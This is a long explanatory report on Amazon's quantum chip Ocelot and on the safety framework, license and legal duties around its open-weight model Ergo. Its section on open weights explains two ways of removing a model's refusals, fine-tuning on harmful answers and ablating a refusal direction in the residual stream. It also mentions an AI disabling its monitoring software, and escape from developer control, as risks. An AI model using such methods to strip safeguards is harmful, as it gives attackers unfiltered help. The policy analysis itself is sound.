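The repetition code that corrects the remaining phase flips is easiest to understand with ordinary bits. Suppose someone stores a 0 as 000, and each copy has a 10% chance of flipping. A majority vote recovers the 0 if only one copy flips, but fails if two or three do. With five copies, 00000, the vote fails only if at least three flip. If each copy flips with probability p, the chances of failure are:

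- Three copies: 3p²(1 − p) + p³
- Five copies: 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The distance of such a code is the number of copies, because all of them would have to flip to turn a stored 0 into a stored 1.

| Chance that each copy flips | Failure at distance 3 | Failure at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.0010% |

The two extra copies cut failures to about a third when the copies are poor and to about a thirtieth when they are good. Besides failing less often themselves, good physical qubits therefore make each addition to the code more effective.

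A quantum computer compares neighboring qubits, because reading the copies to take a vote would destroy the information. Five qubits in a line have four such checks. If qubit 3 suffers a phase flip, its checks with qubits 2 and 4 change, while the other two stay the same. The same pattern would appear if qubits 1, 2, 4 and 5 had all flipped, but if each qubit has a 10% chance of flipping, that is 729 times less likely. The software can therefore correct qubit 3 without learning what the five qubits store.

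### The Ocelot experiment

Amazon lists 14 core components in Ocelot: five cat qubits, five buffer circuits and four check qubits. They occupy two silicon chips, each about one square centimeter, bonded one on top of the other. The check qubits are transmons, an ordinary type of superconducting qubit.

Putterman and colleagues, whose paper appeared in Nature in February 2025, ran this cycle over and over:

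1. The electronics put each transmon in a known state and pause the buffers.
2. Each transmon interacts with its two neighboring cat qubits, so that its state depends on whether their photons add up to an even or an odd number.
3. The electronics read and reset the transmon while the buffers restore the cat qubits.
4. When the run is over, software looks for checks whose results changed and works out which phase flips most likely caused them.

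A cycle took 2.8 microseconds (millionths of a second). With an average of two photons, the cat qubits typically went more than 1,000 microseconds between bit flips but only 27 to 33 between phase flips. Each qubit therefore had a phase flip about once every ten cycles, close to the 10% in the voting example.

The checks could easily have ruined the protection against bit flips. During a check, a transmon in its higher state makes the cat qubit's oscillation shift by half a cycle. If the transmon lost energy partway through, the shift would stop early and could leave the cat qubit in the wrong state. The team solved this by using the transmon's third energy level in place of its second. A transmon that drops from the third level to the second keeps shifting the oscillation at nearly the same rate, and the buffer corrects the small difference. The electronics can also detect the drop, so the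 software can ignore that check.

Putterman and colleagues measured the whole five-qubit line and two overlapping three-qubit sections of it. They reported the logical error per cycle, which is the average of the chances of a logical bit flip and a logical phase flip.

| | Distance 3 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical bit flips per cycle, 1 photon | about 2% | about 4% |
| Logical bit flips per cycle, 4 photons | under 0.5% | under 1% |
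| Lowest logical error per cycle | 1.67% and 1.83% (average 1.75%) | 1.65% |
| Photons at the lowest error | about 1 | about 1.5 |

The longer code's error rate of 1.65% (±0.03 percentage points) is statistically indistinguishable from the better short section's 1.67% (±0.04). In the voting example, by contrast, going from three copies to five cut failures by more than two-thirds.

Bit flips were partly responsible for the disappointing result. The repetition code doesn't correct them, and one bit flip in any cat qubit causes a logical bit flip. This is more likely in a line of five than in a line of three. The checks were also unreliable, and phase flips were so common that the code was close to its threshold, the error rate above which adding qubits does more harm than good.

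The result is still evidence for Amazon's approach. The five-qubit line had fewer logical phase flips than the short sections at every photon number the team tried. In the voting formulas, failures grow roughly as p² with three copies and p³ with five. Ocelot's logical phase flips grew with powers of 1.63 and 1.86 in the short sections and 2.31 in the five-qubit line, so it took more simultaneous errors to make the longer code fail. If bit flips had been as common as phase flips, lengthening the line would have made the logical qubit worse. Ocelot's hardware kept them rare enough to avoid this, but only barely at distance 5.

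Ocelot is also far from being a computer. It stored one logical qubit and did no calculations with it. With a 1.65% chance of each kind of error per cycle, the combined chance is about 3.3%, so the stored information would probably be damaged within about 21 cycles, or 60 microseconds.

### The promised savings

Amazon said at the launch that Ocelot could cut the cost of error correction by up to 90%, a projection for much larger machines. In the same announcement, Painter said that chips of this type could cost "as little as one-fifth of current approaches", an 80% saving, and that a full-scale machine might need as little as a tenth of the usual resources. In *Amazon announces its first quantum computing chip, Ocelot*, Nolan (2025) reports Amazon's estimate as a fivefold to tenfold saving.

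Counting components helps explain such figures. A line of 11 cat qubits needs 11 buffers and 10 check qubits, for a total of 32 components. A distance-11 surface code needs 241, so the line uses 87% fewer. But the comparison is fair only if both codes have the same logical error rate, and the line cannot correct the bit flips that remain.

Putterman and colleagues expect errors in the transmons to limit how well the line can work. Their long-term solution is a narrow rectangular grid that can also correct some bit flips. A 3 × 11 grid would need 98 components (33 cat qubits, 33 buffers and 32 check qubits), which would reduce the saving to 59%.

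The Ocelot paper projects that shorter cycles and better circuit settings could bring a distance-5 code's error rate close to 0.5% per cycle, without longer-lived components. With 11 cat qubits, it projects less than one error in 100,000 cycles. This assumes that the circuits hold their energy about five times as long as Ocelot's, that bit flips happen only about once a second, and that the checks add no errors beyond the cat qubits' own. The paper calls such examples "idealized hypotheticals". The team had come close to one second between bit flips in a separate experiment on a single cat qubit, but not in Ocelot.

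Researchers who favor cat qubits disagree about using transmons. Schlegel, a researcher at Alice & Bob, told Physics World that Amazon's work was innovative but that using transmons meant it still had to handle both kinds of error. He said approaches that eliminate bit flips entirely could reduce the number of qubits by more than another factor of ten. His company is pursuing one of those approaches, and he acknowledged that nobody yet knows which will work better at scale.

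Both approaches need far bigger machines. Ocelot has five cat qubits, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days.

### Amazon's quantum work in 2026

Amazon's main quantum announcement of 2026 came on 15 June, when AWS said it would offer Libra, a fault-tolerant quantum computer from the American start-up QuEra, by 2028. A fault-tolerant computer corrects errors as it runs, fast enough to finish long calculations. Customers will use Libra through Braket, AWS's service for renting time on quantum computers from several companies.

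QuEra stores its qubits in individual atoms and moves them with lasers. AWS expects this method to scale to 100,000 qubits or more in a single unit. Because the lasers can bring any two atoms together, the machine can also use more efficient error-correcting codes. Superconducting circuits like Ocelot's are fixed on the chip, but they work much faster and may be cheaper to manufacture in volume. AWS considers the two technologies complementary. In June it described its cat-qubit devices as still in development.

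Libra's targets are over 256 logical qubits and one error per million operations, according to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Announces 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer and Expanded Multi-Year Strategic Collaboration* (2026). A calculation of a million operations would then finish without an error about 37% of the time, so users could run it several times and compare the answers. A million operations is still a million times fewer than the trillions in the Ocelot paper, so AWS promises only "first scientific applications" in chemistry, physics and materials, with commercial uses to follow.

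Amazon also pays for research outside the company. Its quantum center and the US Army Research Office helped fund *Bosonic Error Correction with Fluxonium*, a September 2026 paper on protecting information stored in oscillators (*Bosonic Error Correction with Fluxonium*, 2026). Fluxonium is a superconducting qubit and a possible alternative to the transmon. The research is useful groundwork for cat qubits, but it doesn't present a successor to Ocelot.

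### Forecasts for useful machines

On 17 June 2026, two days after the QuEra announcement, DeSantis predicted that the first small, commercially useful quantum computers would appear in five to seven years. Amazon had never publicly given a timeline before, according to Arise TV's *Amazon Says Commercially Useful Quantum Computers Could Arrive Within Seven Years*. The predicted range is 2031 to 2033, though the headline of PYMNTS's *Amazon Exec Predicts Commercial Quantum Computers Could Launch in 2031* gives only the earliest year.

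财联社 places the forecast in the middle of the industry's range:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A commercially viable quantum computer | 2029 |
| Julian Kelly of Google, March 2025 | Practical uses beyond today's computers in about five years | 2030 |
| DeSantis, June 2026 | Small, commercially useful machines in five to seven years | 2031–2033 |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, January 2025 | Useful machines in 15 to 30 years | 2040–2055 |

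Some of these forecasts concern different milestones. A machine can solve a practical problem that defeats ordinary computers and still cost more than the answer is worth, so Google's and DeSantis's dates could both be right. QuEra announced that Libra will serve "early commercial and research workflows", which suggests commercial use in 2028 (QuEra, 2026). DeSantis was evidently applying a stricter standard, or was less optimistic than Amazon's partner.

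Huang has since softened his view. His January remarks sent shares of several quantum companies down sharply, and Rigetti Computing lost 45% in a day, according to Fortune (2025). Alan Baratz, chief executive of D-Wave, called him "dead wrong" and said companies such as Mastercard already used D-Wave's quantum technology. Two months later Huang hosted a "Quantum Day" at Nvidia's conference and offered what he called a mea culpa, according to *Mission accomplished* (Buntz, 2025). At the same event, Simone Severini of AWS was more modest than Baratz about current machines, saying they were extremely useful for learning how to build better ones.

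All of these people have a reason to exaggerate. DeSantis probably has less reason than a quantum start-up, since Amazon's income hardly depends on the technology, but he does have a research program to justify. Painter's claim that Ocelot could bring a practical machine "up to five years" closer cannot be checked against the new forecast, because Amazon never said when it would have expected one without Ocelot.

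DeSantis also expected quantum computers to grow steadily afterward, following a pattern like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. If the number of reliable operations doubled every two years, getting from a million to a trillion would take 40 years. Error correction could make progress much faster. In the voting example with good qubits, going from distance 3 to distance 5 takes four more qubits and cuts failures by a factor of 30. But this works only if engineers can add qubits without making the existing ones worse.

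### What quantum computing gains from the new organization

Jassy's memo explained why Amazon was putting models and chips together, but not why it was adding quantum computing. The best argument from people at Amazon is that the company already knows how to develop chips. DeSantis has made this argument, and Severini said in 2025 that AWS's "solid background in custom silicon" would carry over to superconducting circuits. Amazon also compared Ocelot with Graviton, which it developed after years of running other companies' processors.

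Some of this experience should transfer, because both teams have to lay out circuits, package chips, test large numbers of parts and connect them to control electronics. Ocelot's makers also borrowed manufacturing processes from the microelectronics industry. But much of what limits a cat qubit has little to do with processor design. Its circuits work near absolute zero, and tiny defects in the materials can drain their energy. Fernando Brandão, AWS's director of applied science, told Nolan that "we can't just rely on the conventional approaches to how we fabricate chips" and that the team needed new materials with fewer defects.

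The quantum team had access to Annapurna's people before the reorganization. The Ocelot paper thanks DeSantis and Annapurna co-founder Nafea Bshara for their involvement and support. The quantum team, Annapurna and DeSantis were all in AWS at the time, so the new structure mostly preserved an existing link.

Long-term funding may matter more, because Painter expects "several more stages of scaling" and continued spending on basic research, and DeSantis forecasts no commercially useful machine before 2031. A manager who has to meet yearly profit targets could easily cut the work. DeSantis's experience with EC2 and Annapurna makes him well placed to defend a long project.

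He also has more urgent uses for money and attention than he did at AWS, and the job cuts of July 2026 showed that the organization will drop research outside its priorities. Amazon's accounts don't show whether the quantum program has gained or lost from the move.

### Links between quantum computing and AI

At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June, DeSantis described how chips and models could improve each other. In its account of the talk, Amazon mentions quantum computing only as part of his job. His leadership of both quantum computing and AI models doesn't mean that quantum computers will speed up the models.

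Buntz reports that Huang and Krysta Svore of Microsoft suggested a narrower connection between quantum computing and AI at Nvidia's Quantum Day. A quantum computer could simulate molecules or materials more accurately than any ordinary computer. Researchers could then use the results to train an ordinary AI model to predict the properties of similar molecules quickly and with little computation. The AI model would run on ordinary chips, and the quantum computer would only supply data that is hard to get any other way.

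This would help AI models for chemistry and biology much more than a coding model like Ergo, and it depends on quantum computers that don't exist yet. AWS itself has simpler plans to offer quantum processors beside its general-purpose processors and AI chips, so that customers can run each part of a job on the hardware that suits it. Braket already lets customers combine quantum machines with AWS's AI and scientific computing services. That requires a good cloud service more than a common manager for Ocelot and Ergo.

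## Safety testing and legal duties

A capable language model could help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon, whereas Ocelot poses no danger outside its laboratory. Amazon has its own rules for testing models before release, and governments have begun to add legal ones. Amazon wrote its rules before it had an open-weight model, and they fit Ergo less well because anyone can download and alter it.

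### Three dangerous abilities

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It had already endorsed the safety commitments that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave feedback on the text. The framework sets a threshold for each of three abilities:

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
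|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Teach a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one |
| Cyberattacks | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks |

For weapons and cyberattacks, a model's help counts toward the threshold only if it adds something material to what people can get from public research and tools. This is reasonable, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger, but it also means the threshold rises as public tools improve. Amazon gives internet search as an example of a public tool but doesn't say whether other companies' AI models are also public tools. If they are, Ergo could give an attacker a great deal of help without reaching the threshold,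 as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro already gave the same help.

The threshold for AI research is very high because a model must replace researchers to meet it. A model that did 90% of the work would fall short, even though it could let the same researchers do up to ten times as much.

None of the three thresholds covers a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. This gap is notable because Amazon sells agents that work unattended.

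Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a search found no version newer than 2025. The 2025 version still lists the San Francisco AGI Lab, which Amazon closed in July 2026, among the company's investments in safety research.

### Who can stop a release

Under the framework, a model that might be dangerous goes through these steps:

1. Evaluators find out the most the model can do in each of the three areas.
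2. If it reaches a threshold, they report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
3. The developers plan safeguards, and Amazon's senior leadership reviews the plan.
4. Evaluators test whether the safeguards work.
5. Senior leadership reviews the results and decides whether to release the model.

For the first step, evaluators combine automated benchmarks with red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. They also use uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Amazon might give 20 people the model and internet search, give another 20 only internet search, and count how many in each group write a workable plan. If six succeed with the model and three without it, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a small study can miss a real effect.

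DeSantis is almost certainly the senior vice president who would receive the report on a new Amazon model. But the framework gives the final decision to "senior leadership", without defining the term or naming anyone who can veto a release. DeSantis presumably takes part in the decision, and Jassy can overrule him.

Senior leaders have to step in only if the evaluators report that a model has reached a threshold. Otherwise, Amazon reviews the results as part of its ordinary launch process. The evaluators' judgment is therefore very important, and they may not be independent of the people who build the models. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who evaluated Nova 2 Lite, signed their report "Amazon Nova Responsible AI", which suggests they worked in the same organization as Nova's developers. If so, DeSantis manages both groups.

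### The Nova evaluations

Amazon released Nova Premier, the most capable of the first Nova models, in April 2025. A few months later it published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, its first full evaluation under the framework. The evaluation used benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, with outside participation from Nemesys Insights on CBRN weapons and METR on automated AI research. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release.

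The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reports that outside specialists tested Nova Premier's responses to chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and that Amazon used their findings to improve the model. It also reports that the model stayed below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

These results have little bearing on Ergo, a newer model that is much better at the long technical work an attacker might want help with. A model below a threshold may also be just under it or far below it, which matters when its successor is released a year later.

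Krishna and colleagues covered the same three areas for Nova 2 Lite, a weaker model than Nova 2 Pro, and promised reports on later Nova models.

### What Amazon has published about Ergo

In the framework, Amazon promised to publish safety information "in connection with" the launch of each frontier model, and it introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model". Searches in early December 2026 found no published report on tests of Ergo under the framework. Amazon may still publish one, since both Nova reports came out weeks after the models did.

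A late report is less useful for an open-weight model like Ergo, because thousands of people may already have copies that Amazon can't change. If testers find a problem with a closed model two months after its release, Amazon can correct it for every user at once.

### What open weights change

Amazon could remove Ergo from Hugging Face and Bedrock, but it couldn't delete the copies others have already made. By 3 December, two days after the release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers that sold access to the model, including Bedrock. Most of the others could keep running it without Amazon.

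Most of the framework's safeguards also work only if Amazon controls the model. Amazon can filter prompts and answers only on its own servers, and it can't cut off an attacker who uses someone else's. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The remaining safeguards are those Amazon built into the model during training, by removing dangerous material from the data and teaching the model to refuse certain requests.

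Users can undo the refusals in at least two ways. The first is to train the model further on examples in which it answers harmful requests. A fairly small set can be enough, because the model already has the knowledge and the training only has to remove the refusals.

The second method needs no training. An engineer records the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, while the model reads requests it refuses and similar ones it answers. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction associated with refusal. The engineer then edits the parameters so that the layers can no longer add anything in that direction, and the model mostly stops refusing.

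Amazon says it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning. Amazon supervises customers who fine-tune a model on its servers, but someone with the weights can keep trying in private until a method works. Patrick Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo: Was die Lizenz erlaubt* (2026) reported on 2 December that versions of Ergo without its safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face.

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data is harder to undo, because users would have to teach the model what it never learned. This can work for biology, which a coding model hardly needs. It works much less well for cyberattacks, because finding and fixing a vulnerability requires most of the knowledge needed to exploit it.

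Ergo's size makes it somewhat harder for attackers to run. The smallest setup in its serving guides is a server with eight Nvidia chips, which Gupta reports would cost $400,000 to $500,000. But an attacker can rent one by the hour or find a provider that does little to vet its customers.

Ergo's release may not have increased the danger much, since other capable open-weight models were already available. According to Cornelißen, Ergo scores 38 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, so someone who wanted a strong model without safeguards could already have altered a better one. This is a good argument about general ability but a weaker one about long tasks, because in Amazon's own tests Ergo beat Kimi on very long software tasks and finished its work faster, both of which would help in an automated attack.

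### The license and who must follow it

Amazon lets people use Ergo commercially and modify, distribute and sell it, as long as they include the license and follow the acceptable-use policy. Cornelißen points out that the license is not open source, because it restricts some uses.

Under the main commercial restriction, a company that sells access to Ergo through an online service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue from all sources over twelve months. A bank that uses Ergo in its own support chat doesn't need an agreement, however large it is. Amazon could use these agreements to require larger hosts to install filters and watch for abuse, but smaller hosts only have to follow the standard terms.

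The acceptable-use policy bans fraud, attacks on other people's systems and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters, users must test the system, have people supervise it and inform those who use it. Amazon says it didn't design or test Ergo for uses that European law classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and anyone who builds a system for those uses does so at their own risk.

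KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* (2026), citing Amazon's license FAQ, reports that customers may change the model's safety behavior for purposes such as content moderation, as an exception to the ban on removing safeguards. The exception is sensible because a model that refuses to read threats can't help moderators find them. KBY also says the ban covers getting around safety training that Amazon "disabled", which makes little sense and may be a slip for "enabled".

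Either way, Amazon would have trouble enforcing the rule. It can't see what a model does on a private server, and KBY Technologies calls the clause "a statement of intent more than a control". Amazon could sue a company that openly sold an altered version, but someone already planning to break the law has little reason to worry about a license.

According to Millward, Amazon holds that anyone who downloads, fine-tunes or hosts Ergo must evaluate it and put safeguards in place. This is a fair division of work for ordinary businesses. A hospital, for example, knows far better than Amazon which mistakes would be dangerous in its own software, and it controls the servers. But the policy does nothing to reduce the risk from attackers, who won't add safeguards. Amazon can affect that risk only before release, by deciding whether the model is safe enough to give to everyone.

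Amazon hosts Ergo for customers who use it on Bedrock, under AWS's ordinary service terms, and checks their use with automated abuse detection. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes a similar system for customized Nova models, in which software classifies harmful content and no employee reads the prompts or answers.

### The case for openness

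Open weights also make it easier to find out how dangerous a model is. Outside researchers can test Ergo for all three of the framework's dangerous abilities without Amazon's permission. They can remove its safeguards to measure the most it can do, as Amazon's own evaluators are supposed to. They can also examine its internal calculations, and others can repeat the work because a downloaded model doesn't change. With a closed model, the developer decides who gets such access and can replace the model halfway through a study.

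Researchers still can't tell from the weights which data Amazon removed or what its evaluators found. Running tests on such a large model is also expensive, so academic groups may have to rely on hosting companies or on Amazon for computing power.

Open weights give customers control over their data, which matters particularly in Europe. Customers in AWS's European regions can use Ergo on Bedrock only through global routing, which may send their requests to data centers anywhere in the world, according to Cornelißen. A European company that has to keep its data in the EU can run the model on its own servers there. Gupta cites a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using it through Bedrock.

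Openness also helps defenders, because a company can use Ergo to look for vulnerabilities in its own code without sending the code to anyone. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends partly on how quickly companies fix the vulnerabilities they find, since an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed.

### Which laws cover Ergo

Laws on large AI models usually apply above a certain amount of training computation. At six operations per active parameter, training Ergo takes about 330 billion operations for each token (6 × 55 billion). Dividing each law's threshold by that number gives the amount of training text at which Ergo would reach it:

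| Legal category | Threshold | Training tokens for Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, European Union | 10²³ operations | 0.3 trillion |
| Model presumed to pose systemic risk, European Union | 10²⁵ operations | 30 trillion |
| Frontier model, California and New York | 10²⁶ operations | 300 trillion |

Developers of several large open-weight models have reported training them on roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. If FMR used a similar amount, Ergo is clearly a general-purpose model under European law and could be on either side of the systemic-risk threshold. It is probably far below the American threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to the total computation, but it would have to use several times as much as the original training to change that.

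### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a frontier model and have annual revenue above a set threshold. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* gives that threshold as $500 million, which Amazon's revenue far exceeds.

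The computing threshold is harder to check because Amazon has generally not disclosed how much computation it uses to train its models. Amazon has the hardware to reach it: a hundred thousand chips that each did a thousand trillion operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. Even if no Nova model has crossed the threshold, Abbeel's next model could, and the law applies as soon as a developer starts training such a model.

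Under California's SB-53, a large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and review it every year. It also has to post a report before it offers a new frontier model to others, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. According to ZwillGen, a model card can serve as this report if it summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and discloses whether outside evaluators took part. Ergo is probably not a frontier model under the law, so Amazon probably didn't need to publish a report for it.

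Large developers must also send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. Mayer Brown notes that the law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk, but Amazon's 2025 framework has no threshold for it. If Amazon is a large frontier developer under the law, the framework alone would probably not meet the law's requirements.

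New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine is trivial for Amazon, but the deadline could be hard to meet because engineers may need days to work out what an agent did.

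A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether Amazon follows its framework, which outsiders can't do now. This would be especially useful if Amazon's evaluators and model builders share a manager. But if Illinois uses the same computing threshold as California, Ergo alone wouldn't make Amazon subject to the law.

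CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming among the states around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of these models.

### The European rules

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The rules cover Amazon because it offers Ergo in Europe, where its Luxembourg subsidiary grants the license. Amazon must document the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, roughly $20 billion for Amazon.

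Amazon has already published a summary of this kind for Nova 2 Lite. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), which reviews that summary, records that Amazon last updated it on 27 July, less than a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

European law exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Ergo probably doesn't qualify. The Commission's guidelines exclude licenses that require some commercial users to get a separate agreement, and Amazon's $20 million rule for hosts imposes that requirement. Even if Ergo qualified, the exemption wouldn't cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary.

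If Ergo took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, European law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and no open-source exemption applies. Amazon would have to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it found and report serious incidents. Ergo would stay below the threshold with 25 trillion tokens of text and little reinforcement learning, but 35 trillion tokens would put it above. The amount of training data FMR chose could therefore have determined whether European law required safety tests of Ergo.

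People who modify Ergo mostly avoid these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training, and removing Ergo's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.
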